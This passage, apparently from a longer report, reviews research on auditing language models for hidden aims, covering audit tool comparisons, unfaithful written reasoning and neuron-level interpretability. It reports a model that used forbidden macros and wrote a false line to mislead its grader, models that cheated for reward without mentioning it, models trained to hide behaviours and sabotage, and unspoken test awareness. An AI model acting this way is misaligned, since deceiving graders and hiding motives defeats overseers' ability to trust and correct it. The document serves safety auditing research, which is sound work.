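The auditor also had an advantage it would lack with a new model. The researchers had trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the tool's descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them. They had chosen that depth for their main measurements on ordinary Claude models.

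### Audits with and without internal access

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many more models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

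With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different opening passages, which the target continued as plain text, and it did not look inside the target. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

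This seriously challenges the assumption that more access always produces a better audit, but it doesn't show that internal access is useless. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and it often failed to follow up good evidence. When it audited a model with the suspicious habit of writing code to pass particular tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have got more from the same tools. The winning black-box method also requires bypassing the usual chat format, which ordinary customers may not be able to do.

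*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test closer to the hospital's concerns, in which researchers planted biases in clinical models and asked an auditing agent to identify them. The agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. So an auditor who relies on queries is most likely to miss a bias that the model acts on without mentioning it.

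### How faithful is written reasoning?

The gap between what models write and what they compute may be widening. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI had also found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning is probably most informative on hard tasks, where a model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed, so readers lose some of that evidence as models need fewer written steps.

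The May 2026 work on translation tools measured how often one kind of omission occurs, in which a model shows signs of recognising that it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and found signs of this unspoken awareness in 16% of cases. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations.

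These percentages are useful for comparing tests but shouldn't go straight into a formula. The researchers translated 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. If the tool mentioned a test by mistake at one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss real awareness. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell in the relevant passage.

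A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues measured omissions without access to the models' internals. They asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where cheating could earn rewards. The models learned to cheat on nearly every question, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

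In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found even less disclosure in older models, which were not built to reason at length. Only one of the 426 explanations they reviewed mentioned the bias that had led to the answer. The three studies tested different omissions, so their rates do not form a trend. But all three indicate that the absence of a motive from the written reasoning is weak evidence that the motive played no part.

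The hospital could run Chen's test itself by adding "the family is very anxious" to 200 routine letters and counting how many labels changed to urgent. If 40 changed and the reasoning mentioned the family in only 10 of those, staff would know that the reasoning can leave out causes.

### What developers have found

Anthropic now uses translation tools when it audits models before release. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and risks, describes a case from training in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The translations of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

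A single transcript like this can't show how often the behaviour occurs, but it can change a risk assessment by showing that it occurs at all. This transcript bears directly on the claim in Anthropic's later risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The false line was easy to find because anyone could compare it with the code. The translation added evidence about the motive, and a similar motive might also lead to tricks that are harder to notice.

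Internal evidence can also help developers find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations mentioned the other language well before the model used it, often before anything in the question plausibly suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some questions in the training data had been translated into English but their answers had not, and they later found such examples. A black-box test could have measured how often the fault occurred, but knowing the cause lets a developer correct the data.

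The compute these tools need limits how widely anyone can use them. Each translation is about 500 tokens long, so translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. Translating only a sample of the tokens takes less compute but can miss a short episode. If the only revealing passage were 20 tokens long, a random sample of 50 tokens from that transcript would have about a 10% chance of including any of it.

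According to Lindsey's December update, Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims for a complete explanation of its models and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The company already runs monitors based on translation tools in production, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

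### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. One neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weaker responses the researcher includes.

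Other work supports the general direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and its output explains the connection, since it adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

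Neurons are practical for an evaluator to use because they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An assessor who only asked such a model questions might conclude that it could not help an attacker, and so underestimate the harm if somebody stole the weights and recovered the knowledge.

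Even if every neuron in a large model had a clear label, an assessor would still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest neurons for each token and switched off the rest. In the model they tested, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer were enough to keep prediction error within 3% of normal. If such a model had 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neurons for every token. An informal post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extends the test to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

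### What a clean result is worth

The earlier formula for a hidden aim assumed that a harmless model always passes. Real tools also raise false alarms. With q and d as before, and f as the share of harmless models that the tool flags,

P(hidden aim | clean result) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim (q), the test flags 80% of those (d), and it also flags 5% of harmless models (f). Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 855 pass. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to about 2.3%, because 20 of the 875 models that pass have one. An alarm raises it to 64%, because 80 of the 125 flagged models have one.

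A reduction from 10% to 2.3% is useful, but it still leaves about one chance in 44. The hospital might accept that chance for a model that can only label letters, but a company should be much more reluctant to accept it for an agent that can change the code on its servers.

A second tool with the same error rates would lower the probability to about 0.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. Independence is more plausible for a translation tool and a reader of written reasoning than for two autoencoders trained on the same layer.

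The result depends heavily on d, and published tests give very different values. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. The table combines this and the other detection rates with the same 10% starting point and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Test | Detection rate | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean result |
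|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 2.3% |
| Anthropic's agent, ten behaviours | 70% | 3.4% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% | 4.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models, average of all tools | 22% | 8.3% |
| Translation tool on the 2025 model, no training data | 15% | 9.0% |

Most of these tests required the auditor to identify the particular behaviour or aim. The auditor could be more likely to notice that something was wrong than to identify what it was. If so, a clean result would be more reassuring than it appears from the bottom rows.

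Small samples add more uncertainty. Detecting seven out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%, so the 3.4% in the table could be anything from 0.8% to 7%. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated agent caught all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

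### Aims that nobody planted

Even a precise 80% would apply only to the kind of aim that researchers planted. They usually plant one by training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small and readable part of the network, which may make the aim easier to find than one that developed gradually over the whole of training. Their results also varied with how the models were trained. Auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time, on average across tools, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession. Nobody knows whether a naturally occurring aim would resemble either group.

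The auditor's task is also easier in these experiments, because it knows there is something to find and can keep looking and submit its best guesses. In a real audit there may be nothing wrong, and the auditor has to decide when an oddity is worth reporting. Researchers can also only plant aims they have thought of, and they choose ones that produce visible behaviour, because otherwise they couldn't confirm that the planting had worked.

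Planted behaviour could instead be harder to detect than a natural aim, because researchers trained many of these models specifically to hide it, and a natural aim might not be concealed. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues caught had no training in concealment, and the same methods would probably catch a natural saboteur that was no better hidden. An assessor who thinks d is equally likely to be 80% or 20% for natural aims should use the average, 50%, which leaves a 5.5% chance of a hidden aim after a clean result.

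Developers can also lower the detection rate by retraining the models they flag. Suppose a developer audits 1,000 models with the 80% tool and retrains each of the 125 that it flags until it passes. Eighty of those have a hidden aim. If retraining removes the aim from half of the 80 and only the visible signs from the other half, 40 models with a hidden aim now pass, in addition to the 20 that the tool missed. All 1,000 models now pass, and 6% of them have a hidden aim, compared with 2.3% of those that passed before retraining. A developer can limit this by keeping at least one detection method out of training decisions and using it only for the final audit.
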